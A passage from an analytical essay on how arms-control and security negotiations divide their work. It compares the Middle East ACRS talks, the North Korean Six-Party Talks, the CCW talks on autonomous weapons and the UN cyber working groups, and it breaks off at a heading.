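In November 1993 the group divided its work into two "baskets". The operational basket dealt with confidence-building measures, and countries from outside the region led it. Canada took maritime issues, Turkey took the exchange of military information and advance notice of exercises, the Netherlands took communications, and Australia took a regional security centre. The conceptual basket dealt with long-term questions such as verification, the boundaries of the region and a declaration of principles. Egypt expected to discuss nuclear weapons in this basket.

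Several delegates described the division as a tactical compromise to keep any one subject or state from blocking progress. Egypt accepted it on condition that the two baskets moved in parallel. To reassure Egypt, and other Arab states that worried about getting ahead of the bilateral talks, the parties agreed that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed", so they would set finished measures aside until there was a final agreement. Delegates could therefore work on each basket at its own speed, but strict linkage still held back the results.

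A Turkish delegate told Notte and Kane he thought this rule had been crucial to completing the measures, because governments knew they would not have to carry them out until the bilateral talks succeeded. This is a fair point, since a Gulf state that could not risk being seen to reward Israel could still help write rules for ships meeting at sea. But governments that have not put the measures into practice have little to lose if the talks collapse.

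The operational basket produced several results in about a year. In July 1994, Canadian and American warships demonstrated search-and-rescue and incident-prevention procedures off Venice. At the plenary in Tunis that December, the parties endorsed documents on both subjects, according to *Egypt and Israel in ACRS* (Landau, 2001). They also agreed to notify each other of military exercises, exchange information on personnel and training, and set up a regional security centre in Jordan with secondary centres in Qatar and Tunisia.

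Israel, Jordan, Egypt, Oman, Tunisia and the Palestinians agreed to join a communications network so that governments could contact each other quickly to clear up misunderstandings. The network started in The Hague in March 1995, using spare capacity on a European network, and Egypt offered to host the permanent hub.

None of these measures limited weapons, though they could have made an accidental clash less likely. Apart from the temporary network, few went into operation. Jones says the parties never formally adopted any of the texts, although some states informally followed parts of them. A Canadian delegate remembered an Israeli admiral telling a meeting that he would order his commanders to follow the maritime rules, whether or not they were official.

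### How the nuclear dispute stopped the rest

Foreign estimates at the time put Israel's arsenal at 100 to 200 nuclear warheads. Israel neither confirmed nor denied having any, and it had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. Egypt, which had joined, argued that the region could have no security framework while Israel had a nuclear arsenal. Egypt wanted Israel at least to accept a date or a set of conditions for joining the treaty, but Israel wanted peace and mutual confidence first.

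Dividing the work may have made this dispute worse. Landau argues that once there were two baskets, delegates could easily compare progress in one with the lack of it in the other. Egyptian delegates told Notte and Kane that they had let the practical work go ahead hoping that Israel would then begin serious talks on nuclear arms. When that did not happen, they saw each new confidence-building measure as more evidence that Israel was getting what it wanted without having to discuss its weapons.

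Saudi Arabia was the first to object to the declaration of principles, arguing in May 1994 that the text put the multilateral talks ahead of the bilateral ones. By the Tunis meeting in December, the Saudis had softened their position, but Egypt asked for a sentence committing all parties in the region to join the NPT "in the near future". Israel accepted the goal of a zone free of weapons of mass destruction but rejected that sentence.

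Egypt also had a deadline. The members of the NPT were due to decide in April and May 1995 whether to extend the treaty indefinitely, and Egypt could use its support for the extension to press for Israel to join. In February Israel offered to begin discussing a nuclear-weapon-free zone two years after making peace with every state in the region, including Iran and Iraq, and then to consider joining the treaty. In April Egypt asked Israel to start those discussions at the next ACRS meeting and to commit to joining within about two years of peace with Syria and Lebanon.

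Both positions put Israeli membership after peace, so on paper they were closer than the public argument suggested. But peace with Iran and Iraq was much further off than peace with Syria and Lebanon, and a promise to "consider" membership did not commit Israel to anything. Nabil Fahmy, who led the Egyptian delegation, later wrote that Israel's foreign minister, Shimon Peres, went further in a private meeting and offered to join a year after a comprehensive peace. Fahmy advised his own minister to reject the offer because he did not believe Peres had the authority to make it. He says Peres promised a letter confirming the offer, but that it never came.

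The NPT's members extended the treaty indefinitely in May 1995 without an Israeli commitment. Egypt then refused any regional arrangements until Israel allowed ACRS to discuss the weapons-free zone. In September, experts met in Amman to write the mandate for the regional security centres, which were meant to prevent and manage crises, but Egypt blocked the result. The parties also postponed a naval exercise in Tunisia. By the end of the year Washington had put the talks on hold, partly to protect relations between Egypt and Israel. Unlike Moscow, which had eventually separated missiles from space weapons, Egypt never separated the practical measures from the nuclear question.

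### The five North Korean working groups

The Six-Party Talks brought together North Korea, the United States, China, South Korea, Japan and Russia. In September 2005 North Korea agreed in a joint statement to give up its nuclear weapons and programmes, but it carried out its first nuclear test in October 2006. On 13 February 2007 the parties agreed on how to begin implementing the statement.

The agreement created five working groups: denuclearisation of the Korean Peninsula, North Korea's relations with the United States, its relations with Japan, economic and energy cooperation, and a peace and security mechanism for Northeast Asia. The official text, "The World and Japan" Database's *Initial Actions for the Implementation of the Joint Statement* (2007), provides that "in principle, progress in one WG shall not affect progress in other WGs" and that the groups' plans "will be implemented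 as a whole in a coordinated manner".

The two rules are compatible if the first applies to negotiation and the second to implementation. Each group could then draft its plan without waiting for the others, and the governments would carry out all five plans together. But the second rule weakens the first. If Japan and North Korea cannot agree on a plan, the other governments have to decide whether to go ahead without one, which would mean no longer implementing the plans as a whole. A government unhappy with one group can also put pressure on the others by holding back its share of the implementation.

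The text also promised "action for action" and tied aid to North Korea's main steps. In the first 60 days, North Korea would shut and seal its nuclear complex at Yongbyon and let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) return, while the others would begin sending 50,000 tons of heavy fuel oil. In the next phase, North Korea would declare all its nuclear programmes and disable its existing facilities so that they would be difficult to restart quickly. Total aid over both phases could reach the equivalent of 1 million tons of fuel oil. The energy group could not deliver the 95 per cent that remained after the first shipment unless the denuclearisation group succeeded.

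One subject, a permanent peace regime on the Korean Peninsula, stayed outside the overarching talks. The Korean War had ended in an armistice, and the countries directly concerned were to negotiate the peace regime at "an appropriate separate forum".

### From fuel oil to withdrawal

The first delay was over an issue that none of the five groups covered. About $25 million of North Korean money was frozen at a bank in Macau after action by the US Treasury, and North Korea would not close Yongbyon until it got the money back. It missed the 60-day deadline in April and shut the reactor in mid-July, when South Korea began delivering the first 50,000 tons of oil.

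In October the parties endorsed the reports of all five groups and agreed on the second phase ("The World and Japan" Database, 2007). North Korea was to disable Yongbyon's main facilities and declare its programmes by the end of the year. The United States would meet its commitments in parallel with North Korea's actions, based on consensus in the group on US-North Korean relations (NCNK, *Six Party Talks, October 2007*, 2007). These commitments included starting to remove North Korea from the American list of state sponsors of terrorism. The agreement therefore openly linked one group's results to another's.

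American experts began supervising the disablement in November 2007. North Korea completed most of the agreed steps over the following months, but complained that the fuel was arriving too slowly and slowed the removal of fuel rods from the reactor in response. It handed over its declaration on 26 June 2008, almost six months late, and blew up the reactor's cooling tower the next day. President George W. Bush lifted some trade restrictions and said he intended to take North Korea off the terrorism list.

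The dispute over verification began that summer. In July the parties agreed in principle that inspectors could visit sites, read documents and interview staff. The United States also wanted them to take samples, which could help show how much plutonium North Korea had made. It delayed taking North Korea off its terrorism list until there was a plan for checking the declaration. North Korea stopped disabling Yongbyon in August and then began to restore it.

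On 11 October the United States removed North Korea from the list, saying it had an understanding on verification that included sampling. North Korea resumed disablement but denied in November that it had agreed to let samples leave the site. The six delegations met in Beijing in December and failed to agree on a written verification plan. Washington then said no more fuel would be sent until there was a plan, although Russia denied having agreed to that condition. By early 2009 North Korea had received roughly three-quarters of the promised million tons of oil, counting equipment sent in its place.

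North Korea launched a long-range rocket on 5 April 2009, and the UN Security Council condemned the launch on 13 April. The next day North Korea said it would never take part in the talks again and that the agreements reached in them no longer bound it. It expelled the inspectors, and on 25 May it tested a second nuclear device.

| Working group | Result by the time North Korea withdrew |
|---|---|
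| Denuclearisation | Yongbyon closed and partly disabled, but no verification plan |
| US-North Korean relations | Some trade restrictions lifted and North Korea off the terrorism list, but no diplomatic relations |
| Japanese-North Korean relations | No lasting agreement |
| Economy and energy | About three-quarters of the promised aid delivered |
| Northeast Asian peace and security | Draft principles only |

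The three groups that produced results were the most closely linked, since they handled the exchange of nuclear steps for fuel and diplomatic concessions. The Japanese group stalled over North Korea's abduction of Japanese citizens in the 1970s and 1980s. Japan refused to supply its share of the fuel until there was progress on the abductions, so one group's failure affected another, despite the first rule. The security group had the most freedom to proceed alone but produced little, perhaps because the main bargain didn't depend on its results.

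### Was the structure to blame?

Many people involved in both sets of talks would say that the working groups hardly mattered, because Israel was not going to give up its nuclear option in the 1990s and North Korea may never have meant to give up its bombs.

The U.S. Department of State's *Middle East Peace Process Arms Control and Regional Security (ACRS) Working Group* (2001) attributes the failure to carry out the measures agreed in ACRS to "complications in the peace process". Several delegates from smaller Arab states and from outside the region gave Notte and Kane a similar explanation. They pointed to the assassination of Israel's prime minister, Yitzhak Rabin, in November 1995 and the election of Benjamin Netanyahu the next year, after which the bilateral talks stalled.

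The dates do not fit this account well. Egypt blocked the security centres in September, before Rabin's death, and Jones notes that ACRS stalled before the other four multilateral groups. When governments revived the multilateral talks in Moscow in February 2000, they renewed those four groups and left out arms control, according to NTI's *Arms Control and Regional Security in the Middle East (ACRS)*. All five groups were part of the same peace process, so something specific to ACRS must have made it stall first.

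No arrangement of working groups could have settled the nuclear dispute, but it did not have to stop Jordan from opening a crisis centre. Under loose linkage, Israel, Jordan, Qatar and Tunisia could have gone ahead with the centres and let Egypt join later. The group already treated participation in its activities as voluntary. Landau points out that Egypt could have pressed its nuclear case at the NPT conference while still benefiting from the practical measures in ACRS. She notes that other Arab governments knew as much about Israel's presumed arsenal but pressed the issue much less. She thinks Egypt may have been defending its leadership of the Arab world as well as its security.

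Egypt had a reasonable answer. It had little other leverage over Israel, and its delegates had concluded that Israel would never seriously discuss nuclear weapons in ACRS. It might not have agreed to the two baskets without an assurance that they would advance together. One Palestinian delegate called Egypt's insistence on the nuclear issue "noble and necessary". The result still favours Landau's argument, because blocking the measures did not win Egypt an Israeli commitment.

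Loose linkage would probably have saved some of the measures in 1995, but it is less likely to have kept them going for long, because other Arab delegations also thought that implementation should depend on the bilateral talks, which were in serious trouble by 1996. Jones concludes that any future regional security talks should stay separate from the peace process. A Jordanian delegate drew the opposite lesson, telling Notte and Kane that earlier arms-control ideas in the region had failed "simply because they were not tied to any political process". Each may be right about a different kind of agreement. Two navies can agree on signals at sea without settling who governs the West Bank, but Israel would not discuss nuclear disarmament with neighbours that did not recognise it.

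The structure is much harder to blame for the failure of the Six-Party Talks. In ACRS, states could have used the confidence-building measures without a nuclear agreement. In the Korean talks, the fuel and diplomatic concessions were offered in exchange for nuclear steps. If the energy group had been free to finish its work regardless of what happened at Yongbyon, the other governments would have had little reason to send a million tons of oil, and North Korea would have had little reason to disable anything. Verification was a technical necessity as well as a political demand, since a declaration of plutonium stocks is of little use if nobody can check it.

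Dividing the bargain into phases did help. North Korea kept its reactor shut from July 2007 until after it left the talks, and the other governments never had to hand over all of the aid. If the parties had held everything back until they agreed on verification, there would probably have been no shutdown and no aid. The gains were easy to reverse, though, and in November 2009 North Korea announced that it had finished extracting plutonium from the spent fuel rods it had removed from the reactor.

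## One weapons convention with separate protocols, and its talks on autonomous weapons

Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) can adopt rules on one kind of weapon without agreeing on the others, and a state can accept some of the rules and refuse the rest. In ACRS, by contrast, Egypt could hold up a crisis centre because no measure took effect until all of them did. But the CCW's parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision, and for this reason they have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 without opening treaty negotiations.

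Once a person has activated an autonomous weapon, it selects a target and attacks without anyone approving the strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that many military drones do not fit this description, because a remote operator still makes the decisions, and that some autonomous weapons do not use AI at all.

### How the Convention works

Governments adopted the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. It now has 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. The main treaty covers procedure, such as how states join and propose changes, and five protocols contain the rules on weapons.

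| Protocol | Adopted | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| I | 1980 | Bans weapons that injure mainly with fragments X-rays cannot detect |
| II | 1980, amended 1996 | Restricts landmines and booby traps |
| III | 1980 | Restricts incendiary weapons, especially near civilians |
| IV | 1995 | Bans lasers designed to blind people permanently |
| V | 2003 | Requires parties to help clear unexploded munitions after a war |

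A state must accept at least two protocols when it joins the Convention and can add others later. Each protocol binds only the states that accept it. The laser protocol had 111 parties in May 2026, 17 fewer than the Convention itself, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

Any party can propose a protocol on a weapon that the existing ones do not cover. If a majority of the parties agrees, the UN Secretary-General calls a conference open to all states. The conference has to adopt a protocol the way governments adopted the original treaty, by consensus, so a majority cannot create one on its own. The parties can also take up new protocols at their review conferences, which they usually hold every five years. In practice, they need consensus even to give negotiators a mandate. A protocol takes effect six months after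 20 states have accepted it. The protocols on lasers and unexploded munitions each took effect about three years after adoption.

A state can still have reasons to block a protocol that it could simply stay out of. A new protocol gives other governments and campaigners a standard by which to judge all states, including those that don't join. The state's allies may also join, and then refuse to take part in operations that use the weapon.

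Campaigners often cite the ban on blinding lasers because governments agreed to it before anyone had used the weapons in war. Governments also gave up little by agreeing, since no army depended on these lasers. Autonomous weapons are harder to ban because several armies already use AI-assisted weapons and expect to rely on them more.

### The landmine and cluster munition treaties

Supporters of stronger rules have twice given up on consensus and made a treaty outside the CCW. In May 1996 the CCW's parties tightened Protocol II but did not ban anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them. That October, Canada invited every government that wanted a complete ban to return to Ottawa and sign one by the end of 1997. Governments negotiated the text in Oslo under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for mines in Korea, and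 refused to sign when it didn't get them. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty.

Cluster munitions scatter small bomblets, some of which fail to explode at first and kill civilians years later. At the review conference of November 2006, six states proposed negotiating a binding agreement on them inside the Convention. The text is in Human Rights Watch's *Proposal for a Mandate to Negotiate a Legally-Binding Instrument*. Four of the six (Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand) were also among the seven states behind the 2026 proposal on autonomous weapons. The 2006 conference agreed only to more expert discussion of cluster munitions. A United Nations record of the closing session shows that it also ended without a protocol on anti-vehicle mines, after five years of work.

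Norway then offered to host separate talks, which opened in Oslo in February 2007 and finished in Dublin in May 2008. The *2008 Final Document of Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008), from Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs, lists 107 participating states.

The breakaway groups got bans instead of restrictions, along with duties to clear land and help victims. Members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and by 2023 members of the cluster munition treaty had destroyed all the stocks they had declared. Britain, France, Germany and Japan joined both treaties. The landmine treaty also seems to have influenced states that never joined, since the open trade in anti-personnel mines almost stopped for two decades.

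The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out of both the landmine and cluster munition treaties. Russia has used both weapons heavily in Ukraine, and the United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. Lithuania left the cluster munition treaty in March 2025, and later that year Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided to leave the landmine treaty. These departures are probably the best evidence for insisting on universal participation, because the governments had kept to the bans until Russia, a heavily armed neighbour that had not joined, began to look too dangerous.

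Leaving the CCW had another drawback. In 2011 the United States led an attempt to add a weaker protocol on cluster munitions, which would have banned those made before 1980. According to a United Nations record of the conference, Germany was willing to seek a compromise if the protocol was compatible with the 2008 treaty and served as a step towards a full ban. About 50 states refused, mostly because they thought the protocol would legitimise weapons they had already banned. Under the consensus rule, their refusal blocked the protocol, as other states' objections had earlier blocked a stronger agreement, and the major powers outside the 2008 treaty accepted no new limits.

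### From informal meetings to an agreed text

In 2013, the parties first agreed to discuss autonomous weapons. They held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts. In December 2016, they created a Group of Governmental Experts that any party could join.

In 2019 the parties endorsed 11 guiding principles that the group had drawn up. Some confirm that international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. Among other things, that law requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants. Others deal with legal reviews of new weapons and the risk of terrorists acquiring them, and one describes the Convention as an appropriate framework for the subject. None of the principles bans anything, which helps explain why all the parties could accept them.

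Governments then disagreed over whether to go further. In 2021 the United States rejected a binding agreement and suggested a voluntary code of conduct instead (AFP, *US proposes 'code of conduct' at UN for killer robots*, 2021). Two years later 14 states, most of them Latin American, submitted a draft "Protocol VI" on autonomous weapons (Reaching Critical Will, *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, 2023). China said it would support a treaty banning fully autonomous lethal weapons once governments agreed on definitions and conditions were "ripe" (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 4*). The United States still thought it was the wrong time to negotiate a treaty and preferred non-binding declarations on military AI, such as the one it had just issued in The Hague (Breaking Defense, 2023).

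In November 2023 the parties compromised by giving the group three years to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Like Shultz and Gromyko's statement in 1985, the wording let both sides start work without resolving their main disagreement. Supporters of binding rules could treat the elements as the first draft of a protocol, while the United States could treat them as the basis for a voluntary code.

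The group also applied strict linkage to its own draft. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) records agreement as provisional, under much the same rule as ACRS had used, that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". The Convention lets each protocol proceed separately, but that did not help much while its members negotiated each text as a package.

Support for starting negotiations grew quickly. In September 2025 Brazil told the group on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 states had taken that position (Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026)). Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international campaign for a treaty, counted 66 of these states as parties to the Convention, just over half of the Convention's 128 parties. In theory these 66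 could demand a conference on a new protocol, but they would still need every party's consent to adopt the protocol.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening. This description excludes weapons where the person carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the timing. Under the report, states should keep such systems under responsible human command, limit the area and duration of their operation and, where feasible, be able to deactivate them.

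This was less than many delegations had wanted. According to РБК-Україна's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, a Ukrainian news report, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the draft and removed a requirement for a human to check AI-identified targets before a strike. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) complained that the group had mostly restated general legal principles. The ICRC had wanted a ban on autonomous weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict, an idea with wide support, and a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

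### What the November conference decided

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, chaired by Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni. On the first day Russia objected to the presence of observers, including the European Union and civil-society groups, so delegates had to continue informally (Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*). In Australia's *Working paper* (2025), 50 governments had already protested against attempts to exclude observers. The parties had also cut that year's annual meeting to 31 minutes.

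The conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and the parties could not carry out the formal review of the Convention and its protocols, which is the usual purpose of such a conference. But they agreed on a mandate on autonomous weapons just before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed finishing a draft protocol within a year. They argued that negotiators should settle the remaining questions during treaty talks instead of holding more discussions first. The United States proposed a five-year mandate for a non-binding text. It argued that governments could revise such a text more easily as technology changed and could apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The conference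 papers also included a proposal for a protocol by 2028.

| | Intended result | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 days a year |
| Adopted mandate | An instrument whose legal force is undecided | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

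Under the adopted mandate, the expert group will write the instrument from the elements it has already agreed on. It will also recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. It has to reach consensus on both. The group will meet from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, and will report to the parties in 2028.

Thöni told reporters that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed to "develop" an instrument instead (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). According to Anews, he and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement, and Nakamitsu stressed that a binding agreement remained possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

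Both reactions are reasonable. Writing an instrument goes further than listing its elements, and governments have two years for it instead of three. But the United States and Russia did not have to give up their opposition to binding rules, and either can object again in 2028.

### Who blocked a stronger mandate

News organisations disagreed about who was responsible. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) named only Russia. The Guardian wrote that Russia had led the opposition but that other military powers, including the United States, were reluctant to accept a binding protocol. Diplomats told the paper that the Russian delegation had deliberately obstructed the talks, while the Americans had looked for wording that everyone could accept (Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*). A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots'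 drag past deadline* (2026), listed the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules. The Swiss broadcaster RTS named the United States and Russia.

The final document does not name the objectors, but governments had already made their positions clear. On 29 October, in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against a text urging the Convention's parties to negotiate an instrument. In its paper of 4 November, the United States then argued against making such an instrument binding.

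Russia was therefore not alone in blocking a treaty mandate. Under the consensus rule, American opposition would have been enough to stop one even if Russia had been absent. Israel's vote puts it on the same side, although the reports contain little about what its delegates did in Geneva. Russia was mainly responsible for the procedural disruption, and if its delegation had been more cooperative, the parties might at least have reviewed compliance with the existing protocols.

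The United States did compromise on the timetable, accepting a report in 2028 instead of 2031. It might have conceded more if it had been the only country objecting, but nothing in its paper suggests that it would have accepted binding rules. Its delegates told the conference that Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that week, without endorsing a treaty on the subject.

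Other governments' positions were less clear. The Guardian listed Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye among those that preferred a non-binding agreement. Yet Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland's *Working paper* (2025) includes France and Germany among the states that had declared themselves ready to negotiate on the experts' draft. These positions are compatible because the draft did not settle whether it would be legally binding. France also reportedly sought support in Geneva for a mix of binding and non-binding measures. China abstained in the October vote, but the Guardian counted it among the countries that supported or would accept a new protocol.

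### Staying in the Convention or going to the General Assembly

Supporters of a treaty can work within the expert group until 2028 or go to the General Assembly, where a majority can open negotiations and adopt a text. On the last scheduled day of the conference, Magnus Løvold of the philanthropic Lex International Fund said a draft of the mandate looked designed to keep the talks "trapped in the dysfunctional consensus process".

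In the October vote, 163 states supported the First Committee text, five opposed it and nine abstained. The text called for negotiations by the Convention's own parties, so supporting it did not mean supporting moving the talks elsewhere. About 100 states favour binding rules, and only seven sponsored the one-year proposal. Some of the 163 might not follow if the talks moved to a forum that the United States opposed.

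In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria used the consensus rule at a UN conference to block the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. A few days later, the General Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to 3. China and Russia abstained, but China joined in 2020. A majority can therefore sometimes adopt a treaty first and attract a major power later. But no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons that 122 states adopted in 2017.

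The case for keeping the talks within the Convention is strongest for countries with dangerous neighbours. In 2024 the Japanese government argued that states could make effective rules only by consensus and with the participation of countries that have advanced technology. A treaty without China, Russia and North Korea would restrict Japan's weapons but not theirs. However, North Korea is outside the Convention, and China and Russia could refuse to join a new protocol even if they had helped to write it. Insisting on consensus could therefore give Japan rules that its neighbours find acceptable without binding them to those rules.

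Supporters of a faster treaty can point out that autonomous weapons are spreading while the talks continue. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch argued in Geneva that governments can negotiate a treaty in 15 months, the time the cluster munition talks took. A treaty would bind its members even if the major powers stayed out, and might discourage companies and allies from helping others build the banned weapons.

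This pressure would probably be weaker than it was for landmines. Mines and unexploded bomblets are physical evidence of what an army has used, and inspectors can count stockpiles as a government destroys them. Autonomy depends partly on software, and an autonomous drone can cause the same damage as a remotely piloted one. Anews notes that public information does not always show how far humans were involved in an attack. A government could therefore use a banned weapon and claim that an operator had approved the strike. The same problem would arise under a CCW protocol, but the states that build the weapons would at least have had to agree on what counts as human control.

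Moving to a new forum might also save less time than campaigners hope. If the expert group recommended a protocol in 2028 and the parties adopted it that November, it would take effect in about 2031 at the pace of the last two protocols. If separate talks began in February 2027 and kept the pace of the cluster munition treaty, they would produce a text in May 2028, and the treaty would take effect in August 2030. That is only about a year sooner, but the Convention's timetable depends on the United States and Russia both agreeing to a binding protocol in 2028.

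## United Nations cyber talks: from two parallel groups to one mechanism

Supporters of an autonomous-weapons treaty are considering a second forum because the first is stuck. Governments faced a similar situation over cyberspace in 2018, when the UN General Assembly created two groups to discuss the same subject, one proposed by the United States and the other by Russia. Both groups agreed on reports in 2021, and a single permanent body has since taken over their work.

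### The 2015 norms and the failure of 2017

Russia first raised the security of information and communications technologies in the General Assembly in 1998. The Assembly later asked a series of small groups of government experts to study the issue. According to a UN fact sheet, *Developments in the Field of Information and Telecommunications* (2019), the first group failed to agree on a report in 2005, but the next three succeeded. The 2013 report confirmed that international law applies in cyberspace. The 2015 report added 11 voluntary norms for peacetime, under which states should not, for example, damage each other's critical infrastructure or attack the teams that respond to computer emergencies. That December the Assembly unanimously called on all states to follow the report's guidance.

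The next group had 25 members and failed in 2017. Its agenda covered threats, norms, confidence-building measures, help for countries with weak cyber defences (known as capacity-building) and international law. The experts could not agree on the law, including the right to self-defence and the countermeasures a state may take when another attacks its networks. Just Security's *The Sixth United Nations GGE and International Law in Cyberspace* recounts that Russia, China, Cuba and several other countries also objected to including the term "international humanitarian law" at all. Opponents argued that applying this law could make cyberspace a legitimate place to fight. The ICRC replied that the law limits cyber operations in an armed conflict however governments classify cyberspace.

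The group could issue only one report, and only by consensus, so the dispute over law also kept it from reporting whatever the experts had agreed on the other subjects. Putting all the subjects in one report had much the same effect as strict linkage, though no rule tied them together.

### Two resolutions in 2018

The following year Russia proposed an open-ended working group, in which every UN member could take part. The United States proposed another group of experts. The Assembly approved both.

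| | Open-ended group | Expert group |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed by | Russia | United States |
| Assembly vote | 119 for, 46 against, 14 abstentions | 138 for, 12 against, 16 abstentions |
| Members | All UN member states | 25 states |
| Norms | Develop them further and, if necessary, change them or add new ones | Study how to implement them, and possible additions |
| Other special tasks | Study a regular UN dialogue on the subject | Collect members' views on how international law applies |
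| Report adopted | 12 March 2021 | 28 May 2021 |

The American delegate objected that Russia's text imposed a list of unacceptable norms, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves 27 Texts*. Russia's delegate called the American proposal a waste of resources that served narrow Western interests, and presented his own as more open and democratic. Both criticisms had some merit. Russia's text quoted selectively from the earlier expert reports and asserted a right and duty to combat "false or distorted news", which could give governments an excuse for censorship. The American proposal would again have excluded most countries from the talks.

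Given the vote totals, at least 64 of the Assembly's 193 members must have supported both texts. Singapore voted for both, and its delegate said the two groups were compatible. APC, an international network of digital-rights organisations, warned that small diplomatic missions would struggle to follow both groups and that states would probably engage in forum shopping.

Both cyber groups covered threats, norms, law, confidence-building and capacity-building, whereas the working groups in Geneva each dealt with a different kind of weapon. The cyber groups had separate chairs, and neither had to wait for the other to finish. The United States, Russia and China took part in both, so the same rivals could have blocked either report.

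### What each report added

The two reports overlapped a good deal. Both warned about attacks on critical infrastructure, noted that states were developing cyber capabilities for military use, and reaffirmed the 2015 norms. The experts also welcomed the open-ended group's report, published two months before their own.

The open-ended group's main contribution was support from the whole UN membership. The UN General Assembly's *Report of the Open-ended Working Group* (2021) reaffirms the framework that the small expert groups had built. The Assembly had already endorsed that framework in 2015, but its renewed support mattered more because it followed the 2017 failure and because Russia's resolution had allowed the new group to change the norms.

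The experts added detail on how to apply the norms. Under one norm, states should consider all relevant information after a cyber incident. The UN General Assembly's *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021) lists possible examples, such as the incident's technical features, its scale and effects, the wider context, and the results of any consultations between the states concerned. The list is useful to a government deciding whom to blame, but no independent body checks the government's conclusion.

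The smaller group also got further on the law of war. According to Digital Watch's *UN GGE 2021 report*, the group agreed that humanitarian law applies only in situations of armed conflict. Russia and China accepted this wording after resisting the term "humanitarian law" in 2017. Cuba, which had also objected earlier, was not among the 25 members this time.

In the open-ended group, any state, including Cuba, could block a report. The same dispute came up there, and the group reached consensus only by dividing its text. ICT4Peace's *The OEWG Final Report* (2021) explains that one part contained what everyone accepted, while a "Chairman's Summary" preserved proposals that lacked universal support. Governments could therefore disagree about some subjects without losing what they had agreed on the rest, which solved the problem that had blocked the 2017 report. Dividing the text also made consensus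 easier to reach by leaving difficult questions unanswered.

The rivalry does not seem to have delayed either report. The open-ended group finished eight months late because the pandemic forced it to cancel its last session in July 2020, and the expert group postponed a session for the same reason.

Having two groups may even have helped. Each sponsor wanted to show that its format worked, and blocking the other's report would have invited retaliation. But this is a guess about motives, and other things had changed since 2017, including the American president. The stronger case for having two groups is that one built wide support while the other worked out the details. A single process could have done both, for instance by asking a small expert group to draft for the full membership.

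### From two groups to one

On 31 December 2020, before either group had reported, the Assembly established a second open-ended group, which worked from 2021 to 2025 under Singapore's ambassador, Burhan Gafoor. The Assembly did not create another expert group after the sixth finished its work, so the talks returned to a single track.

The new group held 11 substantive sessions and adopted three annual reports before its final report of July 2025. According to IISD, a Canadian research institute, the final report kept the norms voluntary and called on governments to protect AI systems and the data used to train them. Governments had agreed in 2024 on the basic design of a permanent successor, and in July 2025 they settled the remaining details, including how companies and other outside organisations could take part.

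The Assembly endorsed the result later in 2025, creating the Global Mechanism, a permanent forum on state conduct in cyberspace. APC reported in 2018 that a number of Western governments considered both negotiating norms and setting up a new UN institution unacceptable. By 2025 they had accepted a permanent institution, but not binding rules. Russia's decision to open a second forum had therefore changed the venue for talks more than the substance of what governments agreed.

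The mechanism works in five-year cycles, each ending with a review conference. All states meet in a plenary once a year, and two thematic groups hold more detailed discussions. Global Partners Digital (2026), a digital-rights organisation, notes that only the plenary can take decisions, and it must do so by consensus. The mechanism therefore resembles an overarching forum, but its groups are not full negotiating tracks because they cannot conclude their own agreements.

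### The mechanism's first year

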